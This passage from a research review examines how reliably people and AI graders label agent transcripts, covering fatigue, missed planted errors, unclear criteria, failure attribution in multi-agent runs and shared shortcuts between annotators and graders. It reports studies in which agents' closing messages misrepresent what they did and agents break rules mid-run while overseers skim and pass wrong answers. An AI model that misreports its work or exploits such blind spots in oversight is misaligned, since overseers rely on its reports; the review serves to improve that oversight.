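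Another study found almost no link between length and carelessness. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. They measured several signs of shortcut-taking, such as spending little time, copying the passage's wording, and basing the answer on the passage's first or last sentence. These signs' correlations with passage length ranged from −0.09 to 0.13. Their correlations with the number of questions a worker had already written were also weak, from −0.09 to 0.02.

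This is good evidence against the idea that people take shortcuts whenever a text gets longer. However, the passages were 50 to 250 words long, so even the longest takes about a minute to read. One of the researchers answered 80% of the questions correctly after seeing each passage for 30 seconds, so a reader who skims passages this short misses little. The workers were also writing questions rather than looking for mistakes, and the study capped how many they could write, so few had the chance to get tired.

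Time pressure is easier to see when people watch an agent live, since the agent sets the pace. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users. Eight of them said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Supervision still helped in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because people stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. An annotator who reads a saved transcript can pause and scroll back, so the agent's speed should not cause them to miss actions.

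### Decline over time

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a clear case of fatigue. Over ten weeks, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, in seven batches of about 500. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the final batches, and two of the three students produced more runs of five or longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" labelling.

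The run lengths are weaker evidence than they seem. If labels come in random order, the average run has length

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. The final labels were about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 for someone paying full attention. A batch with 57% neutral, 33% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.8. The longer runs could therefore reflect a change in the tweets from batch to batch. They could also reflect students leaning on one label because they had stopped thinking, but the average alone doesn't distinguish the two.

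The falling kappa may have causes other than fatigue. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time share a similar frame of mind. Students working side by side may also have discussed the tweets, even though the labelling tool hid their answers from one another. If so, the early figures were too high, and part of the decline reflects a return to independent work. The later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of the semester, so the students may have been busy rather than tired of labelling.

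Tweet length and the students' speed made almost no difference to agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest speed-up came while kappa was still high.

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy. It analysed about nine million answers, collected over three to nine months, from crowd workers who described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other people's questions. For each worker who completed at least 100 tasks, it compared accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

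| Task | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The people who checked questions became about 25% faster without getting worse. Together with the Setswana result, this suggests that speed is a poor sign of careless work, at least once people know the task.

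Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to see whether people do only the minimum required. Some had to get 96% of the hidden test questions right to be paid, others only 70%. Accuracy averaged between 93% and 95% in every group. People who fell short of the 96% threshold tended to leave rather than improve. In the earlier data, a worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy months later to within 3.4 percentage points on average. For short tasks, then, choosing good annotators probably matters more than limiting how long they stay on a project.

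There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to transcripts. First, each task took three or four minutes and workers could stop whenever they liked, so a tired worker could leave, whereas an annotator halfway through a 300-step transcript has to keep earlier steps in mind. Second, the study judged answers against other workers' majority votes, so mistakes that most people made would not show up. The accuracy figures also missed that, by the study's own cut-off, about 7% of the workers who described images drifted into writing sentences so general that they were true of almost any picture.

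*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* mentions evidence that peer reviewers' performance declines over time. But reviewers take on papers one at a time, so the decline is unlikely to come from fatigue during a long sitting. None of these studies followed people through several unbroken hours of reading, when fatigue seems most likely to matter.

### Overlooked details

Peer review allows a more direct test, because researchers can plant errors in a paper before sending it out. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues took three reports of randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ examined each paper. On average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, missing about two-thirds.

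The reviewers probably had enough time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a trial of reviewer training at the same journal, in which people spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it. There is also no good evidence that training would have helped much. Across four trials with 616 reviewers, it had no detectable effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise.

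Counts like these probably overstate how much reviewers fail to see. Someone who has found two fatal flaws may recommend rejection and stop, since a third wouldn't change the decision. An annotator labelling a transcript as pass or fail could also stop early without making the label wrong. The peer-review figures are most relevant when the label depends on finding a single decisive fault. These figures don't seem to depend on the errors being artificial. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies already present in a set of trials.

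The closest equivalent for AI agents is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the third study, participants judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, four of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer, and could read the agent's full log with screenshots and use a browser to check things themselves. For half of the answers, they also saw a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

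The published averages imply that participants passed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, ordinary and new, and failed only 2 of the 48 right answers. The compounding calculation predicts the opposite pattern for someone who checks every step and sometimes flags a sound one. These participants behaved more like the skimming reader, who passes any answer that gives no obvious reason for doubt.

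Rushing doesn't explain the misses well. With the ordinary display, people spent an average of 252 seconds on wrong answers they passed and 271 seconds on those they caught. With the new display, they spent 234 and 230 seconds. The numbers are small, and participants chose how long to spend, but a shortage of time should have produced a larger gap. The new display did raise people's average confidence when they passed a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

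The earlier studies in the series suggest what went wrong. When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements, though the two displays came with different tasks. In one case, the agent had to compare the cost of aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six attempts it could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead, which made the answer unreliable even if every other step was sound. Only three of the six participants noticed.

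*HANSEL* (2026) describes a similar experiment with somewhat better results. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a five-minute limit. They reached the correct answer in 42 of 56 cases using an ordinary interface and in 46 of 56 using a tool that highlighted the evidence on each web page. One of the wrong answers they checked came from an agent that had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Agents visited only about five pages per task in the collection the tasks came from, so people make these mistakes on short runs too.

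*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) best isolates the effect of an error's visibility. Each of its 36 participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent that returned correct code in one condition, code that failed its checks in another, and code with a defect that the checks did not catch in a third. Participants readily identified the code that visibly failed but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. Others produced evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it, so more reading time might not have helped them.

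### Reading the summary instead of the steps

Many people who check an agent's work never look at most of the steps. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports on four software engineers using a coding agent, one of whom supplied the title. All four paid close attention while planning the task, then engaged less once the agent began producing large amounts of output. They made the easiest check that would confirm the task was done and thought harder only if it failed. Four participants are too few to show how common this is, but Dissanayake and colleagues heard much the same in interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One interviewee rarely looked into what the agent was doing as long as the result worked.

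A reader who relies on the agent's closing message misses whatever it leaves out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final messages with the recorded actions in thousands of real coding sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. The true share is probably lower, because the language model that matched claims to actions credited the agent more readily than a human reader did. In another test, a model guessed from each message alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. Its guesses recovered about a fifth of the record.

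A summary is supposed to leave things out, so low coverage isn't a fault in itself. But coverage was no better in sessions where the user later had to correct the work, so a thin summary doesn't warn an annotator who reads only the ending. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of what it had done. That annotator may therefore see a more orderly account of the runs that went off course.

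Reading every step doesn't guarantee consistent labels either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked which steps in agents' runs contained errors. All had completed a training round and had to support their labels with evidence, yet their kappa (in a version for more than two annotators) was only 0.54. The OSWorld-Pro annotators, who spent many hours on each task, agreed far more closely. The extra time may be part of the reason, but the two groups answered different questions about different runs, and some of the disagreement in *TRAJDEBUG* may be about what counts as an error.

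### How far the evidence reaches

The best-supported claim is that people overlook consequential errors even when they are fresh and have time to look. Studies found this among hundreds of expert reviewers given material with planted errors and among several small groups checking AI agents. People missed errors even in material far shorter than a typical agent transcript. In the one agent study where both can be counted, false passes greatly outnumbered false fails.

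There is much less evidence that annotators get worse as they tire. The largest study found that accuracy stayed stable over months, and the decline in agreement found in the other study could have several causes besides fatigue. Both studies used tasks that take seconds or minutes, so they don't show that people can label transcripts all day without getting worse.

The effect of length itself is also mostly an inference. The arithmetic in the compounding calculation is correct, but it assumes a 1% error rate and treats each step as a separate test, which real readers don't do. The translation study covers articles of a few dozen sentences, and the passages in Cascading Biases were even shorter. A direct test would place the same fault in a 20-step and a 500-step version of one run, assign the versions to annotators at random, and vary how much time they have and when in the session they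 read it.

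## Mistakes, unclear criteria and cases with more than one right answer

Two annotators may label a transcript differently because at least one made a mistake, because the written criterion doesn't settle the case, or because more than one label is right. Agreement rates and kappas don't distinguish these causes, although each has a different remedy and limits a grader's measured agreement differently. The calculations about label errors assumed that every transcript has a single correct label, which means that at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree.

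### Three causes of disagreement

A mistake is a label that the evidence and the criterion rule out. Suppose annotators must say whether an agent's code passed its tests. If the log shows two failures and an annotator answers yes because they relied on the agent's claim that it did, that label is a mistake.

A criterion is unclear if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different labels. Suppose annotators must fail any run in which the agent deleted user data, and an agent deleted a duplicate file. One annotator may fail the run and another may pass it, even though both saw the deletion and applied their own reading correctly.

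A case has more than one right answer if the criterion is clear, the facts are known, and several labels still satisfy the criterion. For example, annotators may have to name a step where a correction would have saved the run. If there are two such steps, either answer is right, and annotators who choose different steps disagree only because the form accepts one answer.

To tell these causes apart, researchers can return to a disputed item with the annotators:

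1. Show each annotator the evidence the other relied on. If one of them withdraws the label on seeing it, the label was probably a mistake.
2. If they accept the same facts, ask what each took the criterion to mean. If their readings differ, choose one, write it down and give similar items to new annotators. Agreement should rise if the wording was to blame.
3. If they also share a reading, ask each whether the other's label satisfies it too. If both say yes, the case has more than one right answer.

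People sometimes give way to a confident colleague, so a withdrawn label is better evidence of a mistake when the annotator reconsiders it alone. Disagreements over whether an agent complied with a policy, such as those in the tau2-bench study discussed later, can result from mistakes, unclear criteria or cases with more than one right answer.

Only mistakes are label errors in the sense of the earlier formulas, and more careful reading raises the ceiling by preventing them.

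With an unclear criterion, the ceiling depends on whose reading the grader shares. Let u be the share of transcripts on which two readings give different labels, and p the share of those transcripts that the annotators labelled by the grader's reading. A grader that applies its reading perfectly then has an agreement of

1 − u(1 − p)

With u = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 90%. But the grader's true accuracy is 100% under one reading and 80% under the other, so it has no single value until somebody chooses a reading. Labels that follow the rejected reading then count as errors and can be corrected.

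If a share d of transcripts has k right answers each, and annotators and grader pick among them at random, a grader that is never wrong has an agreement of

1 − d(1 − 1/k)

If 30% of transcripts have two right answers, and the recorded label is equally likely to be either one, the ceiling on a grader's expected agreement with the labels is 85%. Recording every acceptable label and accepting any of them from the grader raises the ceiling to 100%, but more careful reading doesn't raise it.

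Treating such cases as mistakes gives misleading estimates. Two flawless annotators would also agree with each other on 85% of these transcripts. From that figure, the independence formula would give an error rate of 8% for each annotator and an accuracy of 92% for the grader, even though neither the annotators nor the grader had made an error.

### Error or opinion in legal document review

Lawyers argued about this problem before AI graders existed. In a lawsuit, one side can request all of the other side's documents on a subject, and reviewers decide which documents are "responsive", meaning within the request. Reviewers often disagree, and some commentators concluded that responsiveness is a matter of opinion, so no gold labels for it can exist. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) tested that conclusion on documents from TREC 2009,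 a public evaluation of search methods that used seven mock requests.

Law students and contract lawyers had labelled about 49,000 documents for the evaluation, and participating teams could appeal against any label. Appeals on each request were decided by a senior lawyer who had written guidelines on what counted as responsive. The teams appealed against 2,976 labels, and the senior lawyers reversed 2,652 of them. The reversals affected 29% of all the "responsive" labels but under 3% of the "non-responsive" ones, and changed the teams' scores dramatically.

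Grossman and Cormack sampled 623 of the reversed labels. One of the two researchers read each document alongside the request and the guidelines and marked it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people could differ. Most of the documents were clearly responsive or clearly non-responsive. The researchers had expected most to be arguable, as they should have been if the disagreements were mostly differences of opinion.

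| Senior lawyer's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive, reversing the first reviewer | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Non-responsive, reversing the first reviewer | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Reviewers made some of the mistakes on documents of two or three lines. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reproduces an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. A reviewer marked it non-responsive to a request about the destruction of documents. Another reviewer marked a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues non-responsive to a request about fantasy football.

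The arguable documents included a joke about someone watching "that manly Monday night Football". The guidelines excluded football jokes that didn't mention a specific team, player or game, without specifying whether a weekly broadcast counted as a game. One more sentence in the guidelines would have settled this, so the problem was an unclear criterion. The "arguable" category doesn't separate unclear criteria from cases with more than one right answer.

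To show that people can disagree widely about a plain fact, Grossman and Cormack also asked eleven lawyers, judges and academics which of 25 printed T's were taller than they were wide. The participants could not use a ruler, which would have settled every case. They gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Two participants agreed on all 25 shapes but were right about only 64% of them.

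The document study probably understates how many disagreements were arguable, because it left out the 324 appeals that failed. Even if all of those were arguable, the arguable share would rise only to about 15% of appealed documents. It is less clear how reliable the "arguable" category is. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, rejudged ten of its documents without seeing the earlier labels. Cormack had called nine of them arguable and thought her original ruling on the tenth was clearly wrong. She repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. Only one document was arguable in both their opinions. Both had taken part in TREC 2009, and they invited other researchers to check their judgements.

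*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) gives another reason to doubt that such disagreement is mostly opinion. A well-known earlier paper had called 65% recall and 65% precision a practical upper bound for search systems, because people agreed with each other at about that level. Later systems that learned from reviewers' feedback did considerably better. This fits the view that the people made mistakes, though a system that learns from one reviewer can also learn that reviewer's opinions.

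These results come from a task with written guidelines and a senior lawyer who had the final say on how to interpret them. When annotators have to decide more of the criterion for themselves, a larger share of their disagreements could be legitimate.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

One such task is finding the step where a multi-agent run went wrong. In these systems, an orchestrator typically plans the work and instructs other agents, which browse the web, read files or run code. When the final answer is wrong, developers want to know which agent to fix and what it did wrong.

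*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or a little under half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, then checked one another's work. Each run initially went to only one expert, so there is no agreement rate for independent labels of the whole set.

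The experts also worked from a looser criterion than the paper's. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, and choose the earliest if there are several. The experts' written instructions were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then that agent's first mistake. They were also to "allow for some subjectivity" and to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

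Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs and judged the label uncertain in 14. Some had more than one problem:

- Nine contained several trials, meaning fresh attempts that began with a new plan, and more than one trial could have had its own decisive error.
- In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of them, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
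- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

The seven labels without a clear error look like mistakes, but some may be forced choices, since the guideline required a name in every case. The runs with shared blame may well have more than one right answer.

The runs with several trials are harder to classify. In one, at step 24, a file-reading agent failed to follow an instruction to unzip a file. The system then changed its plan and ran faulty code, which produced the wrong answer. The recorded label is step 51, where the new plan began. That label makes sense if the faulty code was the most serious mistake. By the formal definition, step 24 would be the right label if unzipping the file would have saved the run, but nobody can tell from the transcript whether it would have.

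Ma and colleagues then compared how often two models named the labelled step. The last column is the average over all 29 runs.

| Model | 14 uncertain labels | 15 other labels | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

They conclude that uncertain labels substantially affect measured performance. That is plausible, because a model that finds the real fault can't match a label that marks the wrong step. The labels may also affect which model looks better. GPT-5 is ahead on the 15 runs with more certain labels and slightly behind on all 29, though both differences are small for so few runs.

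But the runs with uncertain labels may simply be harder. In 5 of the other 15 runs, the labelled step is a plain error message from the model provider's content filter, which is easy to spot. The reviewers' notes list more than one trial for 11 of the 14 uncertain runs, so a model has more places to look. Zhang and colleagues found that models' accuracy on this task fell as transcripts grew longer, to nearly zero for the longest.

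Ma and colleagues found the uncertain labels while comparing the models' answers with the labels to learn why accuracy was low, which could also have widened the gap. If they looked more critically at labels the models had failed to match, those labels would be more likely to be classed as uncertain. With so few runs, GPT-4o's gap of 20 points could also be due to chance, although GPT-5's gap of 46 points probably isn't. A better test would be to have new annotators relabel the 14 runs without seeing any model's answer, then score the same answers against the new labels. If bad labels caused the gap, it should shrink.

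Some of the low accuracy came from miscounting steps, not from labels or judgement. GPT-4o often lost count in the runs of the same hand-built system, and in 14% of them it named a step beyond the end of the transcript. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6% to 21%. Adding the annotators' guideline to the prompt raised it only to 24%, and on the automatically built systems it lowered accuracy from 40% to 35%. Not knowing the guideline therefore explains little of the model's disagreement with the labels.

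### Oversight or difference in perspective

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) rejects the assumption that each failed run has one decisive step. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step of 289 transcripts. For each fault, they wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead. The work took each expert about 115 hours.

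The three experts often flagged different steps. Of the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16%, two flagged 28%, and only one flagged 56%. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. That figure appears to leave out steps that nobody flagged, since the split implies that pairs differed, on average, on 56% of the steps that at least one of the three flagged.

Experts can legitimately disagree about which step caused a failure, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another thinks it could reasonably start by writing code, so the two blame different steps for the same failure. MP-Bench therefore keeps every flag and ranks the steps by how many experts flagged them.

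Missed faults alone could produce the same split. Suppose 11% of the flagged steps contain faults that nobody misses, and the rest contain real faults that each expert independently notices one time in three. Then 56% of the flagged steps would be flagged by only one expert, 28% by two and 16% by all three. The BMJ's reviewers also found about one in three planted errors. A model with two adjustable numbers can fit many such splits, so matching this one doesn't show that the experts overlooked anything. But it does mean that the split is not evidence of differing perspectives.

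An unclear criterion may also have contributed. The instructions asked whether each action was correct or incorrect, but In and colleagues interpret a flag as marking a step that caused the failure. A wrong click that the agent immediately corrects is incorrect but harmless, so one expert might flag it and another might not.

Because the experts wrote down their reasons, researchers could easily investigate the lone flags the way Grossman and Cormack investigated reversed labels. They could show each lone flag and its reason to the other two experts and ask whether those experts had missed the fault, understood the task differently or still disagreed. In and colleagues don't report such a check. They report that GPT-5.1 also flagged different steps in repeated runs and consider this further evidence for multiple perspectives, but random errors would also make the runs differ.

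In and colleagues also argue that flawed benchmarks, rather than weak models, explain the poor results on Who&When. On MP-Bench's runs from the hand-built system, the best model scored 0.44 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. However, this measure gives partial credit, whereas Who&When's main measure requires the exact step. The MP-Bench prompt also numbered the steps, and in tests by Ma and colleagues, that change alone more than tripled GPT-4o's accuracy. The new labels may therefore explain less of the improvement than In and colleagues suggest.

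Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, kept the goal of identifying one decisive step but gave annotators more information. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs and includes the instructions and context each agent received as well as its output. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because those transcripts record only the agents' outputs. Such a case can seem to have several right answers because the transcript lacks the evidence to decide between them.

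They measured first-round agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. (They also write that they divided the runs among the three annotators in that round. Alpha needs at least two labels per run, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover.)

Annotators with dozens of steps to choose from would rarely pick the same one by chance, so an alpha of 0.64 means they agreed in roughly 65% of runs, if only exact matches counted. The ceiling for a grader depends on why they disagreed. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, and two mistaken annotators almost never chose the same wrong step, each annotator would be right in √0.65, or about 81%, of runs, and a grader compared with one annotator would have the same ceiling. If nobody made mistakes and everyone, including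 the grader, chose among several right answers with the same probabilities, the ceiling would be about 65%. The best method that Chen and colleagues tested with GPT-4o matched the final labels in only 33% of runs, so disagreement between annotators probably explains little of its shortfall.

Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently from Who&When. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it two steps later, Who&When's definition makes the invention the decisive error, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant's annotators must choose the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both definitions are clear in this case, but a grader that follows one perfectly will be marked wrong under the other.

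### Testing a label by rerunning the system

Who&When's formal definition makes a claim about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the suspect step and running the system again. Ma and colleagues built DoVer to do this automatically:

1. A language model divides the failed run into trials and proposes a faulty step in each.
2. It writes a correction, which changes either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction to another agent.
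3. DoVer restores the system to its state just before that step, makes the change and lets the run continue from there. It does this three times.

The proposed step counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carry out the correction in at least two, the step is partly validated if those reruns get noticeably further than the original did, and refuted if they don't. Any other result is inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the new instruction.

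Ma and colleagues could not test the Who&When labels because the published transcripts don't contain enough information to restart those runs. Instead, they ran the same tasks again, along with some easier ones, and tested GPT-4o's proposals for the new failures. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that require web searches and other tools.

| Tasks | Corrections tried | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
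|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one validated case, the browsing agent had scrolled aimlessly through an archive of astronomy pictures. When Ma and colleagues had it search the archive by date and keyword instead, the system found the right answer. In a refuted case, GPT-4o had identified the error as the browsing agent's failure to find a file, but the agent had already opened that file, and instructing it to do so again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the correction required the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve this task and two others that had been inconclusive.

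A successful rerun shows that the system could still have succeeded from that point with the correction, but it doesn't prove that the original action was a mistake. The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer to the task, so a correction might work because it contains a hint. The system also behaves differently from run to run and might have succeeded without any change. If unchanged continuations succeeded 20% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed in about 10% of cases, and DoVer would count those steps as validated. Restarting several times from the same point without the correction would measure this success rate. Ma and colleagues instead compared DoVer with two methods that give the system feedback at the end of a run. Neither rescued any of 26 failed runs, but this doesn't show how often an unchanged restart would succeed.

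A failed rerun also does not rule out the suspect step as a cause of the original failure. The correction may have been poor, or a later error may have been enough to make the rerun fail. Even a "refuted" verdict depends on a language model's judgement of whether the agents followed the correction and how much progress they made, so the test partly relies on another grader.

Reruns are more useful for showing that a run has several right answers than for confirming that a label marks the earliest decisive error. Ma and colleagues found that different corrections could each rescue the same failed task, which is direct evidence against a single decisive step in those runs. To confirm that a label marks the earliest decisive error, researchers would also have to rule out every earlier step. For a label at step 100, rerunning each earlier step three times would take almost 300 reruns, and testing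 more than one correction per step would take even more.

Chen and colleagues use a shorter test, which changes the suspect step and checks whether the improvement a model predicted appears within the next three steps. They chose this because many failures came from flaws in a system's design, so even a good correction might not make the whole run succeed. With this check, the share of runs in which the method found the labelled step rose from 30% to 33%. But the check only tests whether the correction improves the next few steps, so a step can pass without being decisive for the outcome.

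Rerunning also works only for criteria about cause and effect. It can show whether a different instruction would have led to the right answer, but it can't determine which of two agents deserves more blame or whether a closing summary misled the user.

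## When graders and annotators share the same shortcuts

A mistake that an annotator and a grader both make counts as agreement, so researchers have no reason to reread the transcript. Such mistakes can happen by chance, but they will be common if both rely on a shared shortcut, meaning a surface cue, such as length or a correct final answer, that they use instead of checking the steps. The case against trusting high agreement runs as follows:

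1. People who label long material often judge it by surface cues.
2. Graders rely on some of the same cues.
3. Agreement doesn't show whether two labellers followed the same cue or both read the material correctly.
4. High agreement may therefore show only that the grader follows the cue.

This conclusion is tentative. How much the problem matters depends on how often people and graders rely on the same cues, and the evidence on that is mixed.

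### A worked example

Suppose 100 transcripts all end well, but in 20 of them the agent broke a rule partway through. Annotators catch 5 of these violations, miss 15, and correctly pass the other 80 transcripts. One grader labels every transcript correctly, and another makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Kappa | Violations caught | Correct verdicts |
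|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything correctly | 85% | 0.35 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Repeats the annotators' mistakes | 100% | 1.00 | 5 of 20 | 85% |

The worse grader scores higher on both agreement and kappa. Adding annotators who took the same shortcut wouldn't help, because they would miss the same 15 violations and agree with the first group on everything. The correct grader would then fail the acceptance rule.

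However, part of this result comes from how many violations the annotators miss rather than which ones. The next table shows expected agreement with the labels. It adds a grader that misses as many violations as the annotators do, but at random, and a second case with better annotators.

| Grader | Annotators miss 15 of 20 | Annotators miss 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every violation | 85% | 95% |
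| Misses as many as the annotators, at random | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Misses the same ones as the annotators | 100% | 100% |

If annotators miss most violations, even a grader that misses violations independently of them scores higher against their labels than a correct grader does. If they miss only a quarter, only a grader that shares their mistakes outscores the correct one. Good annotators therefore protect against careless graders in general, but not against a grader that takes the same shortcuts they do.

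### Surface cues in human judgement

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe how annotators could come to rely on style. Someone comparing two answers full of factual statements can easily miss a single false one, and someone who doesn't know a programming language can't follow code written in it. Either may instead judge by which answer is better written. Findeis and colleagues expect long mathematical answers to be similarly difficult, because checking them takes expertise and time.

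Their experiment supports only part of this. They generated pairs of long factual answers, inserted errors into one answer of each pair by hand, and had three annotators choose the better one. The annotators called 18% of pairs a tie and chose the answer without inserted errors in 77% of the rest. The annotators missed errors, but that doesn't show that style misled them. To show that, researchers would have to vary style and errors separately.

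Essay marking provides stronger evidence that a cue can influence human scores. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, a study of an English-language test, raters gave each essay an overall score and six scores for separate qualities. The scores correlated highly, largely because essay length affected all of them. Hosking and colleagues, cited by Findeis and colleagues, found that an answer's assertiveness affects how truthful people judge it to be. In the studies of web agents described earlier, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

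A cue can also be good evidence. A longer essay has more room to develop an argument, and a correct final answer makes it more likely that the steps were sound. An annotator who relies on such cues may label most items correctly. The labels are wrong where the cue is misleading, such as in a successful run that contains a violation, and researchers often use graders to find those runs.

### The same cues in graders

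Researchers have repeatedly found that graders prefer longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested graders that compare answers about images, and some strongly favoured the longer of two answers with the same meaning. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined a related cue, how informative an answer is. In one collection, always choosing the more informative answer would have been right for 68% of pairs, and graders were right for more than 65%. When the researchers removed pairs until the cue was wrong half the time, the graders did only slightly better than chance.

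The evidence is mixed on whether people share graders' preference for rich formatting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both people and graders. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators preferred replies with headings, bullet points and bold type in 57% of their verdicts on 30 pairs, while four of five graders preferred them in 74% to 97%. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the annotators may have had no preference.

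*Judging the Judges* defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. By that definition, a shortcut that graders share with people isn't a bias, and comparing the two can't reveal it. The definition makes sense if a grader is supposed to predict which reply people will like. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) likewise recommends correcting graders relative to human preferences if matching people is the goal. The definition makes less sense if the grader is supposed to find violations, because it should catch them even when people overlook them.

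There is less evidence that a confident tone misleads both graders and annotators. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* lists sentiment and authority among the biases found in graders, but favouring a cheerful reply, or one that cites an expert, isn't quite the same as mistaking a confident reply for a correct one.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists a bias toward ignoring faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how much this can depend on instructions. He took correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of his six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When a grader was given every step but instructed to judge only the reply, it flagged these faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the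 clean runs they came from. When instructed to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

So the grader could find the faults, but the narrower question made it miss some. This is evidence against shortcuts being a fixed property of graders, although finding one fault in a short scripted run is much easier than finding one in a long transcript. Even when told to check each step, the grader usually missed a different fault, an invented promise added to the final reply. A grader that saw only the request and the reply was about as bad at telling those runs from clean ones.

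### The dispute over essay length

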